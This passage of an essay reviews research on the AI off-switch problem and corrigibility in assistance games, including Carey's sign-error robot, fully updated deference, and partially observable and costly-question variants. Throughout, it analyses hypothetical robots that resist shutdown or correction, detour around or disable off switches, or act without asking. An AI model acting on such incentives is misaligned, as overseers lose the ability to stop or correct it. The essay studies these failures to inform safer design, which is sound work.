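Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in their experiment, and checks how often it would have obeyed if each order had been the first it ever received. A robot with a good model should nearly always obey a first order, so if it would often have refused, that suggests its model is missing something, and it then stays obedient for good. In the simulations this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. But it would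 not notice a doctor's advice that came after the trial period, and the simulated humans were designed to be noisily rational, while Milli and colleagues admit that real people are not. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now we should make sure they err on the side of obedience.

### People who cannot compare the options

In the off-switch game, the modeler gives the robot its initial belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the robot learn that belief. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. Here the message is a list of the human's choices. In the paper's example, she compares risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter, and the robot uses her comparisons to estimate how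 much she would like any amount. The robot then considers a new recipe and must decide whether to use it, ask her, or stick with the best one she knows.

They object that Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as someone who sometimes minimises her own utility, which nobody sets out to do. This seems a little unfair, because with only two options the minimiser just represents the human choosing wrongly. Their better objection is that the robot in the earlier model never learns anything about the human's preferences.

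In the signalling game, the human makes mistakes mainly when two recipes are almost equally good to her. Benavoli and colleagues recover the original results. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible person.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Three others, which tracked their uncertainty in different ways, all deferred some of the time and made similar decisions. The first result follows from the proof, but the second suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty may be nearly as good as an exact one. The researchers conclude that we should not build robots on models, such as ordinary neural networks, that give a best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

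Their human also has no reason to lie about her tastes, because the robot will use whatever it learns for her benefit. This partly answers Neth's worry about strategic answers, but only for people who believe that the robot is on their side. (There is an exception for a human who knows in advance that she is about to choose badly. She could do better by misleading the robot so that it agrees with her bad choice.)

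Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a later paper by the same three researchers, considers a human who cares about more than one thing. Suppose a woman judges drinks by taste and by health. Espresso scores 10 for taste and 2 for health, and green tea scores 4 and 7. Neither is better on both counts, and she may have no settled view about how to trade one off against the other. If she is forced to choose, she has to decide on the spot how much each matters. She will choose espresso if she gives taste more than about 45% of the weight. If her weighting drifts between 35% and 55% from day to day, she will choose each drink about half the time.

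When a human has to choose between options she finds incomparable, a robot that assumes she has a single ranking will see her as repeatedly making errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that such forced choices make a fully rational human resemble the fallible one, and that her choices appear noisier the more her values conflict over the options. A robot that is certain of her utility would then have a reason to avoid her supervision, even though she has made no mistakes. The researchers point out that developers usually train language models on forced choices of this kind, in which a person has to say which of two answers is better and can't reply that they are incomparable.

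Their solution is to let her answer that she cannot compare two options. Deferring to a rational human is then once again never *dominated*, meaning that no other move is better for her in every respect. They treat this as recovering the original result, but it is weaker, because it removes the robot's reason to avoid asking without giving it a reason to ask. Suppose she usually drinks tea and the robot is considering espresso. If it asks, she can't say that espresso is better, so she keeps her tea. If it doesn't ask, she gets espresso. Neither outcome is better for her in every respect, so acting without asking her isn't dominated either.

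### Is refusing to defer a fault?

Everyone in this debate agrees that a robot which serves people well will sometimes have a reason to overrule them, but they disagree about whether to call that a failure. Milli and colleagues treat blind obedience as a limitation, because a blindly obedient robot can do no better for us than our own decisions allow. Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally given its own beliefs, but says that this is little comfort if its initial beliefs are strange.

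Few people would want the toddler to be able to stop the car in traffic, but the engineers can prevent that without leaving the decision to the car. They can put the switch out of her reach and give it to a parent with a phone, a competent supervisor to whom the car should nearly always defer. In the game, the robot has to judge how reliable the human is because the rules let it bypass her. In practice, people can make many of these judgments before the robot sets off, and they can discuss and change them, which they can't do with a robot's private estimate of their competence.

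*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* takes the decision away from the robot. A bonus for complying with a shutdown instruction would have to exceed anything the robot could gain by ignoring the instruction, and since the gains from many tasks add up, no fixed bonus would always be large enough. The paper therefore gives the instruction strict priority. The robot first compares how well its options comply with the instruction, and considers the value of its task only to break ties. The human may still be wrong about the task, but the paper assumes that she makes no mistakes about the shutdown instruction, because it is simple enough for anyone to understand.

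A toddler who can reach a self-driving car's off switch is a counterexample to that assumption. The paper partly addresses this problem by requiring surroundings that can cope when the machine stops, such as a qualified pilot who can take over from an autopilot. For the car, this might mean pulling over safely and calling a parent. A mistaken press would then only make the child late for preschool, and there would be little reason to let the car ignore her. Giving the off switch strict priority is harder to defend when stopping is itself dangerous, as it might be halfway through an operation.

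Neth's strongest argument is that the robot's initial beliefs matter much more when the human can make mistakes. With a perfect judge they hardly matter, so the designer's inability to write down a human's utility function does little harm. With a fallible one, the robot weighs her answer against its beliefs, and if those are odd, it may override her when she is right. Writing down good beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as writing down the preferences, so the designer faces the original difficulty again. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that we would approve, and thinks we might answer wrongly, it will go ahead without asking.

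In the hotel example, suppose Alice errs 2% of the time. If Rob is right that the value lies between −10 and 90, a rule that Rob must always ask and obey loses 0.32 per booking on average. If the value really lies between −40 and 60, the rule gains 7.48. The rule is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 4% chance that the second range is the true one. This is a good argument for the advice from Milli and colleagues to err on the side of obedience, at least while we have little evidence about how good a robot's beliefs are. A robot that took this chance into account would ask without any rule, so the danger comes from robots whose beliefs leave it out.

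## What if the robot's uncertainty is mistaken or runs out?

A designer worried about the off switch can give a robot more reason to defer by making it less sure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a simulation that past a certain point this makes the robot less useful.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a designer who builds robots for customers she has never met. She knows from market research how much U, the value of the plan, varies between customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy hint of the plan's value to them. A robot that combines the two by Bayes's rule is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and its belief is called the true posterior. The designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to treat the hints as noisier than they are. In the paper's simulation, this always strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but customers got the most value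 on average when its uncertainty matched the true posterior.

We can see why from the noisily rational woman, who would veto a plan worth 1 about 27% of the time. If the plan's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, asking her loses 0.23 on average. A robot that wrongly uses a standard deviation of 2 expects asking to gain 0.21, so it asks and loses 0.23. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, using 0.5 when the right figure is 2, acts without asking and misses a gain of 0.21. Adding uncertainty to an overconfident robot therefore improves both its deference and its usefulness, and the two conflict only once the robot is less sure than it should be.

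The loss was larger when the robot had more plans to choose from. For an extreme example, suppose each plan is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 10, the robot may propose only one, and the woman never errs. A robot that has learned her tastes proposes the best plan, but a robot that disregards what it has learned has to pick one at random. On average, she gets:

| Number of plans | From a robot that knows her tastes | From a robot that picks at random |
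|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 2.5 |

When the robot has only one plan, its extra uncertainty does no harm because the human can veto the plan if it's bad. If the robot has ten plans to choose from, she can still veto a bad one, but the robot won't learn from her veto which good plan it overlooked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers should represent the uncertainty accurately. This is sensible, but the designer in the simulation knows how her customers' tastes vary. A real designer may be wrong about this without realizing it, and so may her robot.

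### A sign error

Ryan Carey studied robots of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the early name for assistance games). His robot can choose a safe plan, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ stands for the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and gives orders, which the robot uses as evidence about θ.

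With probability 0.1, however, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot then values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It is still unsure about θ and can learn about it from her orders, but nothing it could learn would make the risky plan look worse than the safe one, so it carries out the risky plan whatever she tells it.

This harms her only when θ is 1, which happens half the time. She therefore loses 50 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to her expected value. She never gets more than 2 from any game, so her expected value is negative whatever orders she gives. Her highest possible expected value is −1.05, the sum of 1 from the games in which she wants the risky plan, 0.45 from those in which a working robot takes the safe one, and the −2.5.

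Carey then gives her an off switch. Once the robot has set out on the risky plan, she can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. A robot that decides for itself whether to obey will compare 0 with 2 or 54 and carry on. Its formula rates shutting down as the worse choice whatever her preferences are, so it treats the order as a mistake.

If engineers instead hard-code the robot to shut down whenever she orders it to, she can order the safe plan, then order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky plan anyway. A working robot gives her 1 and a faulty one gives her 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The expected value would rise to 1.45 if she let the risky plan go ahead whenever she wanted it.

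Carey chose these numbers to make the point vivid. If the chance of a sign error were below about 6%, the game without a hard-coded shutdown would have a positive expected value for the human. But a robot with the error would still ignore her orders.

This example doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about U. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Carey was then a research fellow, made this point in *New paper*, its announcement of the paper, saying that the known assurances for such systems depend on strong assumptions that the system is free of errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed the effects of misspecification, meaning errors in the model the robot uses, as a subject for future research.

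### Ways round the button

Hard-coding the shutdown only helps if the order can reach the robot. In Carey's next game, the robot can get to the risky plan by a route that avoids the place where the button works. The faulty robot knows that it would have to obey a shutdown order, and it thinks that the human gives a wrong order less than 1% of the time. Since the detour carries no penalty, the robot takes it. This restores the 5% chance of losing 50 and the negative expected value.

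Rewarding the robot for shutting down fails in the way Soares and colleagues described. If the designers give it a reward of 100 for shutting down, both a working robot and a faulty one will shut down, and the game is worth 0 to the human.

Carey also tries a version of Armstrong's proposed compensation, in which a robot that shuts down receives the payoff it would have expected from carrying on. If the detour lowers the robot's payoff by 0.01, it goes past the button, she can stop it, and she can again get 0.9. If the detour raises its payoff by 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button and her expected value is negative again. The robot's payoffs in these games differ by only 0.02, and no designer of a real machine could expect to control its incentives that finely.

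Making the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes would not help either, because nothing would then determine which one it took. If the designers added a rule that it defers to her whenever it is indifferent, it would always defer, because exact compensation makes it indifferent whenever a shutdown is possible. There would then be little point in building a robot that makes its own decisions. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

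Carey also found a flaw in the trial period that Milli and colleagues had suggested, during which the robot obeys every order while checking how well its model fits those orders. Suppose a woman orders decaffeinated coffee every morning, but the robot's model has only one category, coffee. During the trial, the robot makes what she orders, sees her choose coffee each time, as predicted, and concludes that its model is excellent. When the trial ends, it starts to decide for itself and makes ordinary coffee every morning. In his version, one of the two actions the robot confuses could be shutting down, in which case it would ignore shutdown orders for good.

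### One small part that works

Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases in which every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being right. The off-switch theorem requires nearly all of it to be right, including the robot's initial beliefs, its reward formula, and how it sorts actions into kinds. For the theorem alone to guarantee safety, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. It couldn't update so many beliefs exactly, so engineers would have to use shortcuts, which would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings.

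Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that can override everything else the robot does, with code simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The robot should have no reason to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small reason to keep it, even if the robot's reward function or initial beliefs are badly wrong. He thinks it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but does not do so.

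His own examples suggest that the hard part is ensuring that the robot lets the order arrive. Verifying the module can establish only that the robot stops once the order arrives. Whether the robot lets that happen depends on what it would gain by avoiding the order, and the reward function that determines this gain may contain the error. The module is still worth having, because a robot that has to find a way round a button is less dangerous than one that can ignore it.

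Errors in a robot's goal can also arise during training. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a partly learned goal often gives a machine a reason to avoid further changes to it, since most goals are better achieved by a machine that keeps pursuing them. If so, training itself can produce the dangerous case, a machine whose wrong goal gives it a reason to avoid correction.

### When the robot has learned all it can

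A robot may also start with sensible beliefs and then lose its uncertainty by learning. Suppose a plan is worth 30 to the woman if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and that she gives the wrong answer at a constant rate, whatever the stakes. As with Alice and the hotel, we can work out how many mistakes the robot will tolerate before it does better to act without asking:

| Chance that the plan is bad | Value of acting | Gain from asking someone who never errs | Highest error rate the robot tolerates |
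|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 8 | 31% |
| 10% | 25 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 1% | 29.5 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

The robot can move from the top row to the bottom one quickly. Suppose it starts with odds of 3 to 2 that the plan is good, then watches her and makes four observations, each three times as likely if she would like the plan as if she wouldn't. The odds are now 243 to 2, so the chance of a bad plan is about 0.8%, and the robot will defer only to someone who is wrong less than about once in 180 answers. Her judgment is no worse than before, but the robot has less to learn from her. If it becomes certain, the error rate it will tolerate falls to zero.

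Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It is an objection to the idea that making a machine unsure of its goal will get it to accept correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, describes the argument as an attempt to persuade CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, that its approach won't work. The post gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to consult us about colours only until it finds out.

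Yudkowsky's own example is a machine that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one and believes that people know which it is. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if the machine pursues the right goal, 0 if it pursues a wrong one, and 0.6 if people work without it. Guessing then has an expected value of 1/3. If the machine starts on one goal and sees its programmers walk towards the switch, it concludes that this goal is wrong. Choosing between the other two has an expected value of only 1/2, while letting the programmers switch it off is worth 0.6, so it should cooperate.

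But the machine can also avoid the switch, keep observing people until it is 95% sure of the right goal, and then pursue it. This plan is worth 0.95. The uncertainty that made shutdown better than guessing also makes it worthwhile to stay on and learn. The machine has this reason to avoid the switch as soon as it can foresee the learning, even before it has learned anything.

Perhaps the designers could make the machine believe that watching people will never settle which goal is right. Yudkowsky replies that this would also remove its reason to defer. The machine cooperated because it believed that people's actions depend on which goal is right, which means it can learn about the goal by watching them. If no evidence could settle its doubts, it would act as if it had a fixed goal.

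The same problem arises with the rule that designers give the machine for turning evidence into beliefs about its goal. If they later find a mistake in the rule, the machine has a reason to stop them from changing it, because by the existing rule the new one would lead to worse results. To defer even then, a machine would need to believe that its own conclusions would be worse than ours even after it had taken that belief into account. Yudkowsky compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever city he chooses will be the one where he dies. He suggests that philosophers' theories about such cases might help, but offers this only as a lead.

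### Disable the switch, learn, then decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem in their own model. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's response. They warn that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose the plan worth 30 or −20 has a 40% chance of being bad and the woman is wrong 10% of the time. Asking her is worth 18 − 2.6 = 15.4, compared with 10 for acting at once. Her error rate is well within the 31% limit, so in the original game the robot would ask. Now suppose the robot can investigate for itself, perhaps by reading her old letters, and be wrong only 1% of the time. If investigating lowers the payoff by 1, then disabling the switch, investigating and deciding is worth 18 − 0.26 − 1 = 16.74. The robot is as unsure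 as before, but it expects to find better evidence than her answer, and a working switch would let her mistakes overrule that evidence.

The warning does not apply to a single round with a woman who never errs, because asking her is then worth 18, and no investigation could be worth more.

That changes if the game continues. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible plans. Suppose the robot proposes one, and a woman who never errs tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this plan is bad. But the other plan may be good, and the robot has 99 rounds left to find out and carry it out. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round, and then proposes the other plan.

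The post fixes the game by letting her answer "wait" as well as yes or no. She can then reject one plan without ending the game, so an order to shut down means neither plan is worth carrying out, and the robot has no reason to refuse. The post also notes that robots that disobey in these games tend to pause or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she rejected. The faulty robot in Carey's games does carry out the rejected plan, so this reassurance applies only to robots whose beliefs are roughly right.

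### If the robot is right, does it need a switch?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers what happens if the robot loses its uncertainty. He argues that a robot that correctly knows what we want doesn't need an off switch. He adds that to make sure the robot ends up correct, its initial beliefs must not rule out the truth, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability that starts at 0.

As the off-switch paper noted, the claim that such a robot needs no switch assumes that the robot also knows the relevant facts about the world. The condition on initial beliefs is necessary but not enough, because the robot also needs a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it concludes that you are reluctant to admit your plain tastes.

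Suppose the robot starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a woman prefers vanilla, without ruling out chocolate, which she in fact prefers. If it believes that chocolate lovers ask for chocolate 95% of the time and vanilla lovers only 5% of the time, each request multiplies the odds in favour of chocolate by 19, and three requests are enough to change its mind. If it believes that embarrassed vanilla lovers ask for chocolate 90% of the time, each request multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and it takes 128 requests. If it believes they do so 95% of the time, no number of requests will change its mind.

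A commenter in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* goes further than Russell and accepts that the machine might resist us. The commenter doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling, and has other reasons for doubting that uncertainty about goals would make a superintelligent machine safe. If those other problems magically vanished, the commenter thinks, the machine would still prevent us from shutting it down, but it would do what is good for us, so it would be "aligned but not corrigible". This seems right, but anyone who relies on it has to be confident that the problems have been solved before the machine stops accepting correction, because after that we couldn't correct the machine if we discovered they hadn't been.

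Suppose the robot believes that the plan worth 30 or −20 has a 1% chance of being bad, but the real figure is 40%. The woman is wrong 5% of the time, which is more than the 0.7% that the robot will tolerate, so it acts without asking, and she gets 10 on average. If it had asked, she would have got 16.7, which is the 18 she would get if she never made mistakes, minus the 1.3 she loses by making them. The robot would behave the same way if its 1% estimate were accurate, so she can't tell from its confidence whether the estimate is right.

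Some people defend deference in Yudkowsky's example by pointing out that people who switch off a machine could repair it and start it again. If the machine expected the repaired version to achieve 0.98, it should prefer a shutdown to the 0.95 it could reach by learning on its own. But a machine with a mistaken rule for learning judges the repair by that rule, so it will expect the repaired version to do worse.

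Most commenters on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* who discuss the problem agree that misspecification is what matters. One argues that a robot can cope with an irrational human if it knows how she is irrational, and that full updating causes trouble only if the robot's model of her, or its initial belief about her values, is wrong. This commenter adds that an assistance game lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its goal, but that ideally they could also correct how it forms those beliefs. The commenter doubts that patching the existing theory will achieve this.

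The post's main author agrees that misspecification is a severe problem. Cognitive scientists could build better models of people, but eliminating every error seems impossible, so the author would rather build robots that consider several models of people at once, or that learn by some method other than Bayes's rule. How well several models would work depends on the initial weight given to each. Suppose our ice-cream robot considers both the ordinary account, in which vanilla lovers ask for chocolate 5% of the time, and the embarrassed account, in which they do so 90% of the time. If it gives the embarrassed account a 1 in 1,000 chance, it will consider vanilla and chocolate about equally likely to be her favorite after three requests for chocolate. If it gives that account a 9 in 10 chance, it will need more than 120 requests, since it can keep attributing them to embarrassment. Considering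 more accounts therefore protects her only if the designers give little initial weight to those that let the robot dismiss her requests, and they have to choose the weights before they know which of those accounts matter.

Another commenter, who advised on the post, says that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions, and that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This commenter sees two extremes in assistance games, which aim to do as much good as possible, and strict corrigibility, which aims to avoid ever doing the wrong thing, even when the model is mistaken. A practical machine would need some of both. It should ask only when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, plans it thinks 90% likely to be good turn out good about 90%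 of the time. People can check calibration on everyday tasks, where they soon find out whether a plan was good, but they can't easily check it on the rare, very high-stakes decisions that an off switch is mainly for.

Another approach is to give the robot a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the robot separate goals for deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. Strict gaps between the weights of these goals stop the task from outweighing deference, much like the strict priority for shutdown instructions. Such a robot could learn everything about the task without losing its reason to defer. Its designers would still have to correctly define deference and access to the switch, and a sign error in either definition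 could do as much harm as the one in Carey's game.

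## What if the robot knows things the human does not, or asking has a cost?

Every failure of deference so far came from one player's fault, such as a careless answer, a sign error or a badly chosen belief. But even two faultless players can do better when the robot doesn't ask, if each knows something the other doesn't. In the off-switch game, the human knows U, the value of the plan, and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the case where the human is unsure what the robot is planning, but leave it to later work. This situation is common, since a robot that has checked some code or read a contract often knows more about its plan than the person it works for.

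In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, study a version of the game in which each player sees only part of the situation. The robot still acts, asks or switches itself off, and both players still receive the same payoff. The human is perfectly rational, questions are free, and the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff, as if the two players had agreed on them beforehand.

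### Deleting some files

In their main example, a woman wants a robot to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot gets some code for the job from another program and checks it. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

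| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one and leaves the files where they were.

Suppose the robot always asks. The woman can see only which row she is in. On 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. On 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The payoffs in the four cases are 0, 0, −1 and 5, an average of 1.

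Suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and she gives the same answers as before. Legacy code yields 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, and modern code yields 0 on 1.0 and 5 on 2.0, so the average is 7/4. No other pair of strategies does as well.

The robot shouldn't ask the human about legacy code because her answer would be wrong on both versions. She would stop it on 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allow it on 2.0, where it loses 1. Each answer is still the best one given what she knows. The proof of Theorem 1 requires her to say yes exactly when U is at least 0, and she can't do that because she sees only the average of her row.

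The two would do better still if they could talk. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she would approve the two good cases and stop the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. They would also average 2 if she told the robot her version number and let it decide alone.

### Telling the human more, or the robot less

Garber and colleagues prove a general result behind this. If the robot's observations add nothing to what the human knows, as in the original game, the pair loses nothing when the robot always asks. If the human's observations add nothing to what the robot knows, the pair loses nothing when it never asks. Both results hold even if neither knows the whole situation.

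We might then expect the robot to ask more often as the human learns more, and also as the robot learns less. Neither is true in general. In a variant of the file-deletion game, her system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A, written for 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, written for 1.1 and 2.0:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
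| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 2, she says yes. If it is 1, the code is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 on average, so she says no. The robot does best by asking about both types, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Across the three systems, asking about type A yields a total of 3, whereas running it without asking would yield 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

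Now she learns the full number. On 1.1 the code is worth 0.5 on average, so if the robot always asks, she now says yes, which is right for type B and wrong for type A. Asking about type A yields only 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, while running it unasked still yields 2. The robot therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. The robot asks her half as often even though she knows more, because the extra digit improved her answers about type B but made her answers about type A worse.

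Giving the robot less information can have the same effect. In another example, a robot can try to fix all the bugs in somebody's code. The repair is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, and all six cases are equally likely. A robot that can tell the three amounts apart repairs at once when there are many bugs and asks otherwise, so it asks two thirds of the time and gets an average payoff of 11/6. A robot that can't tell some bugs from many asks only when there are few, which is a third of the time, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

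A little communication can also reduce deference. This example is one of theirs, with the payoffs scaled down and one payoff changed. The robot sees which of three plans it has, the woman sees which of four situations she is in, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Her situation | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
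| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that can't send any signal asks about every plan, and she says yes only in situation 4, for an average of 2.5. If the robot has two signals, such as a red light and a green one, it does best to use them to mark plans 1 and 2 when it asks, and to carry out plan 3 without asking. The average rises to about 3.3. With three signals, it can mark every plan and ask about all of them again, for about 3.5. In the paper's version plan 3 can be almost certain, so a second signal takes the robot from always asking to almost never asking. (The 1.5 is a 1 in the paper, which leaves a robot with two signals just as well off if it always asks, so the change is needed to break the tie.)

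Limiting what the human can say can also make the robot ask less. In one example, the robot asks 40% of the time when she can send it one of two messages, but only 20% of the time when she can't send any.

Garber and colleagues built these games to show that such reversals are possible, and they leave open how often they happen in real situations. A designer who gives the human better information and then sees the robot ask less can't conclude that something has gone wrong, because in all these games better information and more signals never lower the best achievable payoff.

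That last guarantee assumes that the human draws the right conclusions from being asked. In the file-deletion game, she can infer from a question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a woman who ignores such clues, which they think is closer to how people behave when they can't agree on strategies beforehand. Her answers about the files are the same, but more information can now leave her worse off. Suppose the code is worth 1 in her first situation, whichever type it is. In her second it is worth 2 if it is type A and −3 if it is type B, and in her third it is worth −4. If she sees exactly which situation she is in, she says yes only in the first, for an average of 1/3. If she sees only whether she is in the third, she says yes in the other two. The robot then asks if the code is type A and switches itself off if it is type B, for an average of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. A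 robot acting for her benefit would therefore have a reason to show her less, if it could choose what she sees.

### Is this avoiding shutdown?

In the off-switch game, acting without asking counts as bypassing the switch, so Garber and colleagues describe the robot that runs legacy code as avoiding shutdown. But nobody had told the robot to stop, and most people watching would see a program that did a routine job without showing a confirmation box.

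But the robot would also have a reason to resist if she did tell it to stop. Suppose she is on 1.0, notices that the robot is about to run some code, and says no. The robot knows it is legacy code, so it can infer from her refusal that the code will work and is worth 3. If she had said yes, it would have inferred that she was on 2.0, where the code fails. Its best policy with legacy code is to do the opposite of what she says, so it gains nothing from leaving her an off switch that works as she intends.

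If the robot could tell her that the code is legacy code, she would withdraw her objection, but the game doesn't let the players talk. "Avoiding shutdown" is therefore a fair name for the robot's incentive, but the incentive disappears if the robot can explain itself and she understands and believes it. An explanation she can't check may not be enough, and Garber and colleagues have in mind powerful machines with far more private information than a code checker has.

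They also ask why anyone should mind the robot not asking when that gives the woman the highest payoff. They answer that payoffs are often a poor summary of what people want. The table above, for instance, doesn't account for a woman who would simply like to be consulted before anything touches her files.

### When every question costs something

Garber and colleagues assume that asking the human carries no penalty, and they credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original results need this assumption. Freedman and Gleave extended the off-switch game to 100 rounds in a forum post. Letting the human answer "wait" solved one problem with the longer game, but two others were harder to solve together.

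In their longer games, the robot can propose a plan covering many rounds, including when it will ask again. Long plans are hard to judge. In their example, a person allows a good plan 90% of the time and mistakenly shuts the robot down the other 10%, and they expect such mistakes to become more common as plans get longer. A robot that knows this has more reason to disregard her, as with a careless human in a single round. They suggest that she approve only plans that check with her before every small step. She can easily tell whether a plan does this, and small steps are easy to judge. But the number of questions she has to answer then grows with the number of steps.

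In the hotel example, where the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, asking her gained her assistant Rob 8. If asking costs *k*, it is worth 18 − *k*, while booking without asking is still worth 10. Rob asks if *k* is below 8 and is indifferent at exactly 8. If *k* is above 8, Rob books without asking, even though Alice never errs and Rob thinks there is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel.

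The surer Rob is, the lower the price at which it stops asking. If the range of possible values stays 100 wide and there is a chance of *x*% that Alice would dislike the hotel, asking gains x²/200 for any *x* up to 50. Beyond 50, Rob's alternative is not to book, and the gain falls again in the same way. Rob therefore asks only in the middle of the range:

| Cost of a question | Rob asks if the chance that Alice would dislike the hotel is between |
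|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% and 98% |
| 0.5 | 10% and 90% |
| 2 | 20% and 80% |
| 8 | 40% and 60% |
| 12.5 or more | never |

Any price at all will therefore stop a robot that is sure enough.

Alice shares the payoff, so she doesn't want to be asked either when questions cost this much. If a question costs 9, a rule that Rob must always ask would leave her with 9 instead of 10. This reasoning depends on Rob's beliefs being right. Suppose a question costs 1, and Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice will dislike the hotel when the real figure is 40%. Rob expects asking to gain only 0.5 before the cost, so it doesn't ask, and she misses a gain of 7. If questions were free and Alice never erred, Rob would ask despite its mistaken belief.

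Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Suppose it does 200 such things a day, each with a 1% chance of being unwelcome. If an unwelcome action reduces the human's utility by 1 and answering a question reduces it by 0.1, asking every time would prevent an average loss of 2 a day but cause a loss of 20. Freedman and Gleave conclude that such a robot would be safe but practically useless, and that a good assistant will sometimes act on a plan of uncertain value without asking.

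They are unsure whether to call that robot corrigible. It acts before anyone can stop it, like the robot that bypasses oversight in the original game, but it still values people's opinions and will shut down if told to. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and trying to define behaviour that is close enough to it to avert disaster. Their examples are the disobedient robots that paused or asked again, though they don't claim that robots in such games always or usually fail so mildly. Researchers would then need to find out how much risk near-corrigible behaviour leaves and how easily a change of assumptions would undermine it.

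The robot that skips burdensome questions doesn't fit that description very well. It acts without pausing or telling anyone its plan, so nobody has had a chance to reject it. It is tolerable because it stops when told, but that helps only if somebody notices in time. There is usually time when the robot is rinsing plates, but seldom when it is sending money. A sensible robot would therefore count an irreversible mistake as a larger loss and ask even when an error is much less likely.

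### Deciding where to spend attention

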